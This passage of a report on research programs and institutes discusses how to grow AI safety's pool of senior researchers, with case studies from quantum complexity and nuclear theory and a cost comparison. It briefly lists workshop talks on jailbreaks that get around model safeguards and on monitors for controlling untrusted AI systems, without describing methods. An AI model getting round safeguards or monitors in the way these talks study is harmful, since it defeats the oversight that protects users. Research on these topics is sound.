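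If Aaronson gave OpenAI 70 per cent of his time for both years of his leave, that came to 1.4 senior-years. He hasn't said how much time he gives AI safety now, but a third of his time over the three years of his grant would add one more senior-year.

The formula leaves out work done during the program itself. Ten visitors staying four months supply at most 3.3 person-years of work, and newcomers spend much of that time learning. The formula also leaves out the visitors' students, who may matter more in the long run but won't be senior for years.

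### What visitors take home

Most visitors to a semester program probably go home and carry on much as before. In the invented example, eight of the ten did. A sceptical funder could reasonably prefer to pay one person to work on the subject every day.

But a visitor who does switch fields can bring the new field to a place where nobody works on it yet. Much of AI safety is concentrated in Berkeley, where staff told ARC's visitor from physics that ARC's building held fifteen to twenty safety organisations. A student in Texas is more likely to hear about the subject from a professor in Austin, who can also supervise the student, than from any of those organisations.

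ARC found its visiting physicist in much this way. Mike Winer, an ARC affiliate and physics postdoc at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, met the physicist at a workshop in New York. Soon afterwards Winer gave a talk at Yale about his work with ARC, and he suggested a visit over dinner that evening. If Winer had worked only in Berkeley, he might not have been at either event.

Visitors can also take new results home. Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist from Austin, spent part of autumn 2026 on sabbatical at the Simons Institute, where she studied OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. She gave two talks on the proof in Berkeley and then repeated them in Austin. Nearly 200 people attended in person or online, according to *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (Aaronson, 2026). Moshkovitz, who is married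 to Aaronson, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, so the visit didn't change her subject, but it helped her explain a very difficult proof to colleagues at home.

This kind of spread depends on the visitor's position. Aaronson had tenure, doctoral students and eventually a large grant. A postdoc with a year left on a contract can't build a group, and may have to return to an older subject to get the next job. A professor with no money for students may remain the only person in the department who cares about the new field. For people in these positions, a job at an institute may be the only realistic way to stay in the field.

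## Who sets the research agenda

Experienced researchers who enter a new field still need problems to work on, as Aaronson found. Program hosts and permanent institutes influence which problems people hear about and which they can get paid to study.

### Boards and directors

At an institute that hosts semester-long programs, the funder chooses the broad subject. *Simons Foundation Launches Three Math Sciences Initiatives* reported that the foundation chose the theory of computing for its new institute and then convened a panel of experts to define the scope. Within the subject, a board chooses among researchers' proposals. At SLMath, the committee considers them three times a year. Even a successful theme ends with its semester, and researchers who want to continue it there have to compete for another slot.

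An institute's agenda depends mostly on whom the director hires. When Preskill hired Kitaev, Caltech's institute took on his interest in anyons, and no board had to approve the theme. Permanent researchers may stay for decades and usually help choose later colleagues, so a founder's early preferences can last a long time. Researchers can change their minds, but an institute can't replace all of them every few months as a program host does.

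### A common language for physicists and computer scientists

In quantum Hamiltonian complexity, a Simons Institute theme in spring 2014, two groups of researchers had to understand each other's terms before they could share problems.

A puzzle shows what the groups have in common. It has a row of switches and a list of rules, each of which forbids some settings of three switches. Each broken rule adds one unit of energy. A setting that obeys all the rules has zero energy, and if no such setting exists, the lowest possible energy is at least one. A public talk during the program explained that the physicists' problem is a more general version of this puzzle (announced in Bay Area Science's *Quantum Hamiltonian Complexity*). Particles replace the switches, and the forces between them replace the rules.

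The quantum version is harder. Checking one rule can disturb the particles that another rule depends on. The particles can also be entangled, so nobody can describe them fully one at a time. A general state of n qubits takes 2ⁿ numbers to write down, so 300 qubits would need about 10⁹⁰. In 1999 Kitaev showed that finding the lowest energy is, in general, as hard as any problem whose answer a quantum computer could check.

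Many real materials may be much simpler than this. According to a conjecture called the area law, the entanglement between a region and its surroundings grows with the size of the region's boundary, not with the number of particles inside. Doubling each side of a square region quadruples the number of particles but only about doubles the number on the edge, so the entanglement should roughly double. In a chain, a segment's boundary is its two ends, so the entanglement should stay below a fixed limit however long the segment is. Matthew Hastings proved this in 2007 for chains with a gap between their two lowest energies, which helped to explain why physicists' methods for simulating chains worked so well.

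Hastings's proof used advanced analysis that few computer scientists knew. *Quantum Hamiltonian complexity and the detectability lemma* (2010) described such tools as a major barrier to computer scientists participating more fully in the field.

Gharibian, Huang and Landau tried to lower that barrier with *Quantum Hamiltonian Complexity* (2014), a survey they finished that January, as the program was about to start. It has a glossary of physics terms for computer scientists. A "spin-1/2" particle, for example, is a qubit, and choosing a "Hamiltonian model" is like choosing which kinds of rule a puzzle may contain. The survey also gives a separate history of the subject from each side and reworks a 2006 algorithm by Sergey Bravyi to replace mathematics that computer scientists seldom use. For more detail on the physics, it refers readers to other surveys or to a physicist.

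The program deserves only part of the credit for this, because a small Berkeley reading group did the work on the survey. The group met regularly in spring 2013, with a few students and one remote participant in Madras. Two of the survey's three authors listed the Simons Institute as their address, and the coming program gave them an obvious audience.

Earlier papers had also already identified the main problems. The 2010 paper described proofs of area laws as a "holy grail" and listed the quantum PCP conjecture as a major open question. *Hamiltonian complexity* (2011), a survey for physicists, called area laws a guiding problem and explained that existing methods failed in two dimensions. Gharibian and colleagues listed both problems again. The program brought together people who could work on these problems and gave them several months to learn each other's methods.

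The program also helped to rule out a conjecture, which can save a new field years of effort. Some researchers had hoped that an area law would hold for any network of interacting particles, not just for regular grids. *Local tests of global entanglement and a counterexample* (2014) disproved this, and according to its acknowledgments, part of the work was done at the program.

### Nuclear theory in Seattle

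The Institute for Nuclear Theory in Seattle has a longer record of hosting programs. The US Department of Energy created it after a 1988 review of the field recommended a national centre. By 2003 it was running three programs a year, each lasting about three months with 60 to 90 visitors. A national committee chose the themes from researchers' proposals.

NSAC's *A Vision for Nuclear Theory* (2003), a panel's review of the field for the government, called the institute a huge success. It credited the programs with helping significant new research directions to develop, though its account of the institute doesn't name any. The panel consisted largely of nuclear theorists, relied heavily on 79 replies to questionnaires sent to researchers with grants, and recommended more money for nuclear theory. Its members knew the institute well, but they also had good reasons to praise it.

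The panel's figures do show that the field changed direction:

| Share of the nuclear theory work that the Department of Energy supported | 1986 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Structure of nuclei | 46.5% | 28% |
| Structure of protons and similar particles | 27.5% | 33% |
| Hot nuclear matter | 15% | 25% |
| Nuclear astrophysics | 4% | 10% |
| Physics beyond the standard theory | 6% | 3% |

The areas that grew gained 21.5 percentage points together, so about a fifth of the effort moved in seventeen years. Over almost the same period, the number of professors and staff scientists with government support fell slightly, from 188 to 179, so the new areas must have grown mostly because people changed subject or because universities and laboratories replaced those who left with people who worked on something else.

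The programs may have helped, but new equipment was probably more important. Two large accelerators had come to dominate American nuclear physics, and one of them was built to study hot nuclear matter. This gave theorists plenty of reasons to move towards that subject, even if they never attended a three-month program in Seattle. The institute is more likely to have influenced astrophysics, since the panel specifically mentioned programs that overlapped with that field.

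The Seattle institute spent about $0.9 million on workshops and visitors in 2003, so its three programs cost at most $300,000 each on average. That is low enough that a committee choosing three themes a year can risk being wrong about one.

The panel also defended permanent groups at national laboratories as crucial for projects that take longer than a doctorate or the years before a professor's tenure review, and for projects that need unusual technical skills. Its main example was large computer simulations.

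### Fashion and inertia

Program boards may favour subjects that are already popular. SLMath asks for proposals in areas of current research interest, and a board won't consider a theme without several respected organisers, so an important problem that only two people care about is unlikely to get a semester. SLMath partly makes up for this by running workshops that revisit fundamental problems as well as workshops on hot topics.

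A fashionable research theme can still be a good choice. IVADO, an AI research consortium in Montreal, worked with the Simons Institute on a semester about large language models in spring 2025, and planned one on autonomous AI agents for that autumn. Agents were a fashionable theme, but also a timely one, because companies were rapidly turning language models into agents.

Participants can also change direction faster than the board can. Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the 'Complexity' Category*, reports that during her sabbatical in Berkeley, Moshkovitz spent nearly all her time for several weeks on OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, working with Subhash Khot, who had proposed the conjecture, and others. A board could not have scheduled this work a year ahead, but a host with talented visitors and free time could accommodate it.

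Leaving problems unfinished is a more serious weakness. The area law in two dimensions was still unsolved when the 2014 program ended. Some researchers had money to continue. Grantome lists a five-year, $1.2 million NSF grant at Berkeley for related research, starting that September. Dorit Aharonov led a group in Jerusalem with its own European grant for quantum Hamiltonian complexity, according to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*.

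Progress on the two-dimensional problem was slow. *An area law for 2D frustration-free spin systems* (2021) dealt with a special class of systems in which one state can satisfy every rule at once. Part of that work took place during the Simons Institute's 2020 quantum program. On 6 October 2026, more than twelve years after the first program, OpenAI released a two-dimensional area law that relies on a gap in the energy of the whole system. *The Rényi area law conjecture is false below α=1 in high dimensions* (2026) cites this result and settles a related question about other measures of entanglement. Researchers could keep working on the problem after the theme lapsed in 2014 only because they had posts and grants elsewhere.

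Permanent institutes may have the opposite problem of keeping a subject too long, but there is little direct evidence on how often this happens. The closest large study covers the European Union's research programmes, which fund projects at universities, companies and institutes.

In *Collaboration, Integration, and Thematic Exploration in European Framework Programmes*, Orsanigo, Louf and colleagues (2026) analysed 122,570 descriptions of projects funded since 1984. They used a language model to turn each description into a point, with similar projects close together. For each year, they calculated the shortest total length of lines needed to connect all the points and compared it with the length for the same number of random points. The real projects were always closer together than the random points, and the difference tended to grow. Most of the expansion into new areas happened in the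 early programmes.

Orsanigo and colleagues think existing skills, equipment and collaborations keep drawing new projects towards old themes. That is plausible, but their comparison probably exaggerates the trend. Real projects would never be spread evenly over every possible combination of words, so they were bound to be closer together than random points. Their average distance would also shrink as the number of projects grew, even if the range of subjects stayed the same. If descriptions vary in k independent ways, the average line gets shorter roughly in proportion to n^(−1/k), where n is the number of projects. The number of projects a year rose about sixfold between the first programme and the one that began in 2014. With k = 20, a number chosen only for illustration, the average line would shrink by 9 per cent:

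6^(−1/20) ≈ 0.91

The random points varied in 1,024 ways, so their average would hardly change. Some of the growing difference could therefore come from the larger number of projects rather than narrower interests.

Even if the trend is real, it doesn't show that institutes are especially slow to change. European projects end after a few years, and researchers compete for new ones, much as they compete for semesters at a program host. If old themes persist in that system, setting an end date isn't enough to get researchers to explore new subjects, because the same experts may keep proposing the same subjects to reviewers who already like them.

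### AI safety at the Simons Institute

AI safety researchers disagree about which problems matter most, so the field is a hard test of whether a meeting can produce a shared agenda. The Simons Institute held several relevant workshops between 2024 and 2026, but did not devote a whole semester to the subject.

The 2024 workshop covered alignment (how to make AI systems do what people intend), trust, watermarking and copyright. Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song discussed all four in a lecture that Class Central lists as *A Sociotechnical Approach to a Safe, Responsible AI Future*. Copyright and the control of very powerful AI have little in common except that both involve language models.

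Yoshua Bengio, Siva Reddy, Sasha Rush and Umesh Vazirani organised a five-day workshop on safety in April 2025, as part of the semester on language models. They wanted to discuss how to keep a superintelligent system safe, and to compare two theoretical approaches. One is Bayesian, in which a system considers many possible explanations and keeps track of its uncertainty. The other is based on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some of its behaviour.

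IVADO's *Safety-Guaranteed LLMs* lists 23 talks. Most speakers were academics, but others came from OpenAI, Anthropic, the British government's AI Security Institute and several nonprofits. Murfet spoke about the mathematics of learning, and Jacob Hilton of ARC spoke about estimating the probability of failure from a model's internal workings. IVADO also paid for 32 professors and students to come from across Canada.

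The speakers addressed very different problems. Reddy talked about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Ethan Perez of Anthropic discussed using monitors to control untrusted AI systems. Shafi Goldwasser asked what cryptography could contribute, and Michael Cohen of Berkeley assessed the risk that advanced AI agents would cause human extinction. Members of the public interrupted one talk to demand a complete stop to AI development.

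The week doesn't seem to have produced a shared problem list. IVADO's *Ensuring the Future of Safe AI* (2025) groups the talks into themes, such as robustness and interactions between AI systems, and links to the recordings. It reports that people challenged each other's assumptions but doesn't mention any problems they agreed to put first. The schedule included only one hour of panel discussion, and apparently nobody had the job of writing a list.

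In November 2025 the Simons Institute held a workshop on theoretical aspects of trustworthy AI. Claire Tomlin, who works on automatic control, pointed out that control engineers guarantee safety only within the assumptions of their models, and asked how they could use modern AI in systems where failure is dangerous (Simons Institute, 2025). This is a good question for bringing control engineers into AI safety, but it does not set a research agenda by itself.

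An afternoon workshop on AI governance followed in April 2026, with a California state senator and a former White House adviser as the main speakers. Funcheap's *AI Governance Workshop* describes a plan to turn some of the field's scattered research into more concrete findings for policymakers. That was closer to setting an agenda, but the workshop had only four and a half hours to do it.

Other short meetings have produced agreed documents. *Science of Safe AI* (2025) is a research agenda based on a one-day NSF workshop in Philadelphia, which Tomlin also attended. Four researchers led the discussions. In October 2026, 32 mathematicians met at Harvard for two days, divided into five working groups and agreed on recommendations about AI and mathematical research. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) covers hiring, publishing and shared tools. It is easier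 to agree on these than on which theorems to try to prove.

The April workshop in Berkeley produced no list, even though it was longer than these meetings. Its organisers had planned lectures. A semester program that wants a shared agenda should choose a few people to write it and set aside time for others to object.

### Convening first or building a group first

The best argument for convening early is that nobody yet knows which approach to AI safety will work. An institute's founder has to hire people before knowing which approach works, and those people will naturally continue with what they know. A semester program can put supporters of several approaches in the same building and let them question each other for months. If one approach turns out to have a fatal flaw, the funder hasn't promised anyone a career working on it.

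Convening a field early can also make it easier to join. *The Role of Theory in Trustworthy & Interpretable AI*, the announcement of a three-day STOC workshop in June 2026, noted that generative AI had developed largely without theoretical computer science. It suggested several questions for theorists, including how to trace a model's behaviour to its training data and how to recognise text written by AI. But theorists may prefer these questions because they are easy to state precisely, so a list written mainly to attract theorists could leave out the dangers that are hardest to define.

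The same disagreement is a reason to let a small group set the agenda. When people don't agree on what they are trying to prevent, a meeting may produce only a list of everyone's favourite problems. A few researchers with one idea can spend years testing it, and outsiders can judge it much better once there are some results. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a small nonprofit, follows this approach with two agendas of its own, one on the personas that language models adopt and the other on ways to make conflicts between AI systems less harmful. Its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) includes a published set of research ideas on personas among the first half-year's results, so a small group can also write a problem list for others.

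But a small group can be wrong for years, especially if everyone in it was hired because they believed in the same idea. It needs regular criticism from people whose jobs don't depend on the answer, and visitors from a semester program could provide some.

In quantum Hamiltonian complexity, the small group came first. Aharonov, Itai Arad, Zeph Landau and Vazirani were publishing together on the quantum PCP conjecture by 2009 and on area laws by 2011. They relied on university posts and grants and had no institute of their own. By 2014 they and others had proven a few results and clearly stated some open problems, and newcomers could learn both from the survey.

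Parts of AI safety may already be at that stage. The *Guaranteed Safe AI Workshop* in Berkeley brought together scientists who had independently arrived at similar ideas about giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees, and a position paper on the principles and difficulties followed. They could agree on a paper partly because they already agreed on so much. A semester on one such approach would be much more likely to produce a useful problem list than a semester on AI safety as a whole, provided the organisers also invited some people who thought the approach was mistaken.

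## How short AI safety is of senior researchers, and what it has built so far

Semester programs and permanent institutes both need researchers who can judge whether an approach to AI safety is any good, and many people in the field say such researchers are scarce. Most of the evidence comes from interviews, though, and some experienced organisers think that people who can run projects and organisations are even harder to find.

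### What employers say

In the last three months of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, most of them concerned with technical safety. They said that many talented junior people wanted to join the field, but there were too few senior researchers to supervise them. A senior researcher can mentor only a few people before supervision gets worse, even when there is money to hire more.

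Organisations therefore look for people who need little supervision. The best evidence they can get is a recommendation from a trusted colleague who has worked with the candidate. Hiring this way is sensible for each employer, but it prolongs the shortage because juniors who can't get a job don't get the experience that would make them senior.

The interviewees also thought that AI was raising the standard for newcomers. AI agents could already build whole software features, but experienced engineers got more out of them because they noticed bad designs and asked for corrections. Juniors often accepted the AI's output, which someone later had to rewrite. Employers expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors for routine technical work and more people with "research taste", the ability to choose promising problems and set priorities without constant guidance.

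AI has improved a lot since those interviews. When Resolution's founders announced their institute in 2026, they wrote that coding agents had made automated experiments feasible. They thought AI still lacked the best researchers' judgement about which theorems to prove and which experiments to run. That supports what the employers said about juniors, but seniors may not keep this advantage for long, since the founders also hope to collect data that would help AI models acquire this judgement.

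MATS describes the study as a synthesis of impressions. Teichman didn't report how many senior posts were vacant or how long they had been open, so it is hard to say how bad the shortage is. Some larger organisations had people who could supervise new staff, but internal headcount limits stopped them from hiring.

Self-interest probably doesn't explain why MATS reported a shortage of supervisors, because that finding is awkward for an organisation that trains juniors. MATS did choose the organisations, though, and runs a training program for the same job market. Teichman concluded that fellowships like MATS's play a crucial role in hiring, and the post ended with an appeal for donations.

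*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of posts and documents on hiring, reaches a similar conclusion. It is not fully independent because it relies partly on Teichman's interviews, but it also cites research by BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses. According to the review, research managers are particularly hard to find. They don't have to be great researchers themselves, so some people who would do only average research might be more useful as managers.

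### The case that organisers are scarcer

Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that run programs for people entering AI safety, argued in spring 2026 that the field was limited most by a shortage of generalists, such as program managers, recruiters, chiefs of staff and founders. They based this on two years of running programs and on conversations with about 30 senior leaders.

In their experience, an advertisement for a research job often attracts dozens of qualified applicants. One for a generalist may attract hundreds of applications, but at most five from people who are competent, know the field and care about its aims. They counted about 20 research fellowships and about seven fellowships for other roles. They expected the research fellowships to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, and the others around 300.

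Kairos and Constellation also think an extra researcher is worth less than before, especially one outside the top tenth, because the field has more good ideas than people to carry them out. They add that AI may automate safety research sooner than most other work. If so, a funder who spends years turning professors into safety researchers could finish as the need for them falls.

The main weakness of this argument is that Kairos and Constellation's figures don't separate senior researchers from junior ones. Dozens of qualified applicants for a research job may include nobody who could supervise a team. The field could easily have more juniors than its supervisors can take on and also too few managers. The two organizations agree that the problem of supplying strong researchers is far from solved. They also had an interest in making the argument, since the same post announced their own program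 for generalists, the Generator Residency.

MATS has since moved some way towards their position. Its *Founding and Field-Building*, the description of a ten-week track for founders and managers, says that high-impact organisations are "increasingly bottlenecked by management and scaling".

Organizations can usually hire accountants and lawyers who know little about AI safety, but people who run fellowships or advise donors need to know the field well. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes most of the available candidates as either committed but junior, or experienced managers who don't share the field's aims. It also estimates that AI safety has only a few dozen grantmakers worldwide, too few for the field's needs.

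A shortage of generalists can also make it harder to recruit senior researchers. Thirty visiting professors need someone to arrange housing, workshops and introductions, and to keep in touch with them afterwards. An established program host already has staff who do this, while a new one would have to compete for generalists, who Kairos and Constellation say are the hardest people to find.

### How many people work in the field

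The most recent broad count is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). It estimates that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work, such as governance and advocacy. The same author's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. Technical work therefore grew by about 26 per cent a year and non-technical work by about 71 per cent:

300 × 1.26³ ≈ 600

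100 × 1.71³ ≈ 500

The author listed as many organisations as possible and estimated the staff of each with Google searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool. Readers pointed out that the count missed dozens of organisations that do at least some safety work. It also leaves out researchers who divide their time between safety and other subjects. Elsewhere the count is too high. One reader, who worked at a centre listed with 25 staff, thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. The total is probably too low by an unknown amount.

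Kairos and Constellation put the number of researchers at "a few thousand", several times the technical count, but don't explain how they got this figure. It may include fellows, students and people who work on safety part-time, and the field has presumably grown since 2025.

Neither estimate says how many of these people are senior, but a rough calculation shows how fellowships could use up their time. If 2,250 research fellows each spend three months in a program, about 560 are taking part at any moment:

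2,250 × 3 ÷ 12 ≈ 560

That is almost as many as the 600 researchers in the whole technical field in the 2025 count. If each mentor took five fellows, a generous number chosen for illustration, the programs would need about 112 mentors at a time. That would be nearly a fifth of those researchers, who also have their own work and junior colleagues. The real burden may be lighter, because some fellows study policy and some mentors come from outside the count.

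### Programs that last days or months

Most temporary programs in AI safety are very short or meant for people early in their careers. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, runs two-day Alignment Workshops for established researchers. It held the *San Diego Alignment Workshop* (2025) just before NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, when many of the people it wanted to attract would have been travelling there anyway. Earlier workshops were in Singapore, Vienna, New Orleans and the San Francisco area.

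The San Diego speakers included Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Santosh Vempala, a theoretical computer scientist, explained why language models confidently state falsehoods. The program also included breakout discussions and one-to-one conversations. Professors who can't leave home for a semester can attend a two-day meeting, but studies of other short meetings suggest that such events lead to only a few new partnerships.

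Iliad, an organisation for applied mathematics in AI alignment, teaches the subject in three- or four-week courses. The August 2026 course came right after Iliad's conference, so people could attend both in one trip. Iliad selects applicants by their estimated mathematical strength, which should suit a mathematics professor who knows nothing about AI safety. It also runs a fellowship for people who want to do research with a mentor.

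MATS offers more money and more time. According to MATS, fellows in its winter 2027 program will receive $6,400 a month plus housing, meals and travel, and those on technical tracks can spend up to $16,000 a month on computing. It now runs three fellowships a year. About three-quarters of fellows continue into a funded extension of six to twelve months, so most stay longer than a semester.

The MATS fellowship is mainly a way into the field. Kairos and Constellation place it just before a first job as a junior researcher. It may be too short even to test junior researchers. Employers told MATS that three-month projects often fail to distinguish people who can work independently from those who do well only under close supervision. Some therefore wanted longer trials, while others preferred four-week trials so they could see many more candidates.

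OpenAI also runs a fellowship with Constellation. In Toronto, the Fields Institute's Centre for Mathematical AI has advertised two-year postdocs in mathematics for AI safety. These give recent PhDs much longer to learn the subject, but they are no use to a professor who wants to try it.

Mathematicians could make a longer visit to Sydney in late 2025, when Daniel Murfet, Susan Wei and Geordie Williamson organised a program on what neural networks do and how they learn. The program, described in the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Mathematical Science of AI Safety*, ran from 3 November to 12 December, long enough to begin a project but less than half a semester.

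Of the programs here, only the new Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI) plans to give professors from another field a full semester:

| Program | Length | Mainly for |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI's Alignment Workshop | Two days | Established machine learning researchers |
| Iliad's intensives | Three or four weeks | People strong in mathematics who are new to alignment |
| Sydney's program, 2025 | Six weeks | Mathematicians |
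| MATS fellowship | Ten to twelve weeks, often extended | People seeking a first research job in the field |
| Generator Residency | About eleven weeks | Junior generalists |
| Iliad's fellowship | Three months | People strong in mathematics who want a mentor |
| MAISI, from January 2027 | One semester | Mathematics professors |

### A semester for mathematicians

MAISI will bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco area to learn from and work with people who develop the most advanced AI models. Coefficient Giving has provided an initial $10 million (Hemmadi, 2026, *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*).

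Jacob Tsimerman, a professor at the University of Toronto, is a co-founder and the scientific director. He won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in July 2026 and then took leave to work on AI safety at OpenAI. He had worried about AI for years, and in 2025 he co-wrote a paper on ways it could lead to the deaths of all or almost all humans.

Tsimerman argues for involving mathematicians because nobody yet has the right ideas for making a superintelligent system safe, and mathematicians are comfortable working on problems without known answers. He particularly wants to use the numbers inside a neural network to understand what it has learned. Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* describes MAISI's plans to teach visitors the existing theories quickly so that they can build on them. Visitors will have seminars, working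 groups and guest lectures, much as in a university mathematics department. MAISI will publish through blogs and lecture notes when journals would be too slow.

MAISI's plans make it look more like a program host with a single subject than the institute it calls itself. It doesn't belong to a university, so it avoids the kind of dispute that closed the Future of Humanity Institute, but it will have to do much of the work a university would have done for it.

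MAISI is also moving fast. Tsimerman announced it in September 2026 and its first full semester starts in January 2027, while the Simons Institute asks for proposals at least fourteen months ahead. Planning must have begun before the announcement, but professors usually arrange leave well in advance, so the first group may include more people who already had a sabbatical or a sympathetic department than people with the most useful skills.

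Thirty professors staying for four months would supply at most ten person-years of work. MAISI could add far more senior research time if some of them kept working on AI safety afterwards, but nobody will know how many do for at least a year or two.

### Two institutes for theorists

The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) is in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner who had directed the Simons Institute, founded it in August 2026 with the cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Adam Tauman Kalai. Kalai left OpenAI's Safety Systems team to do this, and had also served on the program committee for FAR.AI's San Diego workshop.

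RESI's founders want AI safety to develop as cryptography did. People used to design codes, wait for someone to break them, and then patch them. Modern cryptographers instead define precisely what security means and build systems that satisfy the definition under stated assumptions. The founders argue that testing an AI system can reveal failures but can't establish that an important class of failures is absent. They hope to find definitions and designs that provide some assurance that such failures are absent, and to prove which kinds of assurance are impossible.

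RESI plans to bring together researchers from computer science, mathematics, economics and law in working groups. The leaders of each group will decide how it works, and visitors will keep the institute in touch with universities and AI companies. Much of this resembles the Simons Institute, but RESI will stay on one subject, AI safety. Its founders think that exceptional people gathered in one place can make progress quickly, as sometimes happened in cryptography. They also think safety will be harder to add once AI is built into medicine, finance and defence.

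RESI had not yet chosen its working groups' topics or leaders when it published these plans. It accepts donations from the public through a page called *Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI)*.

Resolution has much more money and a clearer target size of 40 to 80 full-time staff. It was founded in May 2026 under the name Sequent, according to Built In Charlotte's *Resolution*. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the British government's AI Security Institute, leads it.

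Resolution's founders initially hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million. According to NeuronFeed's *Resolution secures $160M grant to accelerate AI alignment research*, $108 million of the $160 million grant is base funding, and the rest depends on Resolution's computing needs and hiring.

Besides the benefits of sharing a building, Resolution's founders give practical reasons for a large organisation. AI companies may refuse to share their most advanced models with outsiders who can't keep them secure, and one large institute can spread the cost of security over many projects. Automated research also needs a lot of computing power, and the founders expect one large organisation to raise the money for it more easily than several small ones.

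These are good reasons for an institute that wants to experiment on advanced models. They matter less to a mathematician who mostly needs a blackboard and people to talk to, which may be why MAISI can start with a sixteenth of the money.

A large institute could push everyone towards the same ideas, so Resolution will give several research directors wide freedom over their subjects, hiring and team culture. They will all report to Irving. Even Resolution has had to compromise on the single building to get the people it wants, and will let some researchers work remotely from London, Melbourne and elsewhere.

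The founders considered joining an AI company instead. They chose independence partly so they could warn the public loudly if they found only obstacles to making AI safe. They also think the companies' safety teams have settled on too few approaches, and that urgent work on current models tends to draw people away from longer-term questions.

### New York's network

In November 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University. It is mainly a research network, since its more than 80 researchers will stay at their home institutions around the state. Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech and Jeannette Wing of Columbia University are the interim directors.

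Donors led by Tom Secunda, a co-founder of Bloomberg and a Binghamton graduate, gave $30 million. The State University of New York is investing an initial $25 million in research, and the state is providing further support, according to *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026). Researchers will use computers from Empire AI, a separate $500 million public-private project.

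New York Governor Hochul wants scientists who don't work for AI companies to check the companies' safety claims. CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026) reported that these scientists will examine whether AI systems can be manipulated, produce dangerous results or compromise privacy. The center will also develop standards for policymakers and work with the state office that is registering large AI developers under a new safety law.

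A network suits this job fairly well. The state can draw on specialists in subjects as different as hardware security and biology without asking them to move to Binghamton, and they can study large models remotely on shared computers. The network also let the center start with 80 researchers ten months after the state first announced it, while Waterloo's quantum institute took more than a decade to reach about 30 professors.

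But the two numbers measure different things. Newsroom America's *Columbia's Jeannette Wing Named Interim Co-Director of New York's AI Safety Research* (2026) describes the center as drawing on these researchers' existing expertise in AI safety and security. If each of the 80 gave the center a tenth of their time, it would have the equivalent of eight full-time researchers, and some of that work might have happened anyway. The state's planned national recruitment drive could add more, particularly if universities use it to hire from other subjects.

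### Researchers inside the AI companies

Senior researchers could also come from the companies that build the most advanced AI. In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio called on their safety-minded staff to leave. Those who left could lead teams at the new institutes or supervise students at universities.

AI safety may have few senior researchers. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggested that everyone working on safety at the leading companies might fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's summary of the column puts the number at about 373 people across four companies, or 3.4 per cent of their staff, with roughly 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. Olson does not disclose the counting method, and many of the 373 are presumably junior.

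If a tenth of them left, those 37 people would almost meet Resolution's lower hiring target. But they already work on AI safety, so moving them would not by itself add senior-years to the field. The move would help if they trained more people outside the companies than they had inside, or worked on important problems that the companies neglect.

Their departure would also hurt the companies' own safety work. Employers told MATS that outsiders can't study how to build safety methods into commercial models, because the work depends on the companies' own systems and on balancing safety against many other demands. It also requires senior engineers with years of industry experience, who would be hard to replace.

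## Choosing for AI safety: a worked comparison

Nobody has measured how many visiting professors stay in AI safety after a semester program, so a funder who wants more senior researchers in the field has to guess. But the funder can calculate how many would have to stay for the program to be better value than an institute. That number is surprisingly small, provided the program doesn't take too much time from people who already work on safety.

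### The steps

1. Find out which shortage is holding the field back. Ask a dozen organisations whether they would rather have another senior researcher, another manager or the same money for computing, and how long their senior posts have been vacant.
2. Count the outside seniors who might come. This takes a list of names and a conversation with each person on it.
3. Check that anyone the program persuades would have a post, money for students and enough computing to continue.
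4. Set a time horizon, the date after which extra senior work would be worth much less.
5. Compare the cost of an added senior-year under each plan, and include the time that existing safety researchers would give up.
6. Choose a plan, which may combine several forms.
7. Decide in advance what would count as failure, and who will judge it.

If most organisations would rather have a manager, the funder should probably pay for managers first. The answer may change before a program starts. MATS distinguishes "iterators", who quickly run experiments within an established approach, from "connectors", who create new approaches. In late 2025 employers mostly wanted iterators, but most of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more routine work. Professors from other subjects seem more likely to be connectors. MATS has not formally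 checked how well its similar 2024 report predicted hiring, so a funder should ask again shortly before sending invitations.

AI companies want many of the same professors. Tiku (2026) reported in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* that Google and Anthropic hired three leading economics professors between May and July 2026. A list of suitable people may therefore shrink quickly once the funder starts calling them.

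Researchers who leave universities often do so for access to computing. According to *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, 张's Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, the Berkeley computer scientist Joey Gonzalez expects most colleagues who joined AI companies on academic leave to stay there. He said that anyone who had used a company's resources would find it very hard to return to research with poorly equipped students. Participants in a semester program have to go back to those conditions after only four months. At the maximum MATS allows its technical fellows, computing would cost $192,000 a year. A funder should find out who would pay for it before the program starts.

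### A program and an institute

Every figure in this example is an assumption:

| | Semester program | Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $3 million | $50 million over five years |
| Senior researchers | 25 visitors from other fields | Eight employees, four of them new to the field |
| Time given to AI safety | Half, for five years, by each visitor who changes subject | All of it, for five years |
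| Added senior-years | 2.5 for each visitor who changes subject | 20 |

The program costs $120,000 per visitor, about what one funder granted per fellow for the Center for AI Safety's philosophy fellowship. The institute's budget also has to cover junior staff, engineers, computing and rooms.

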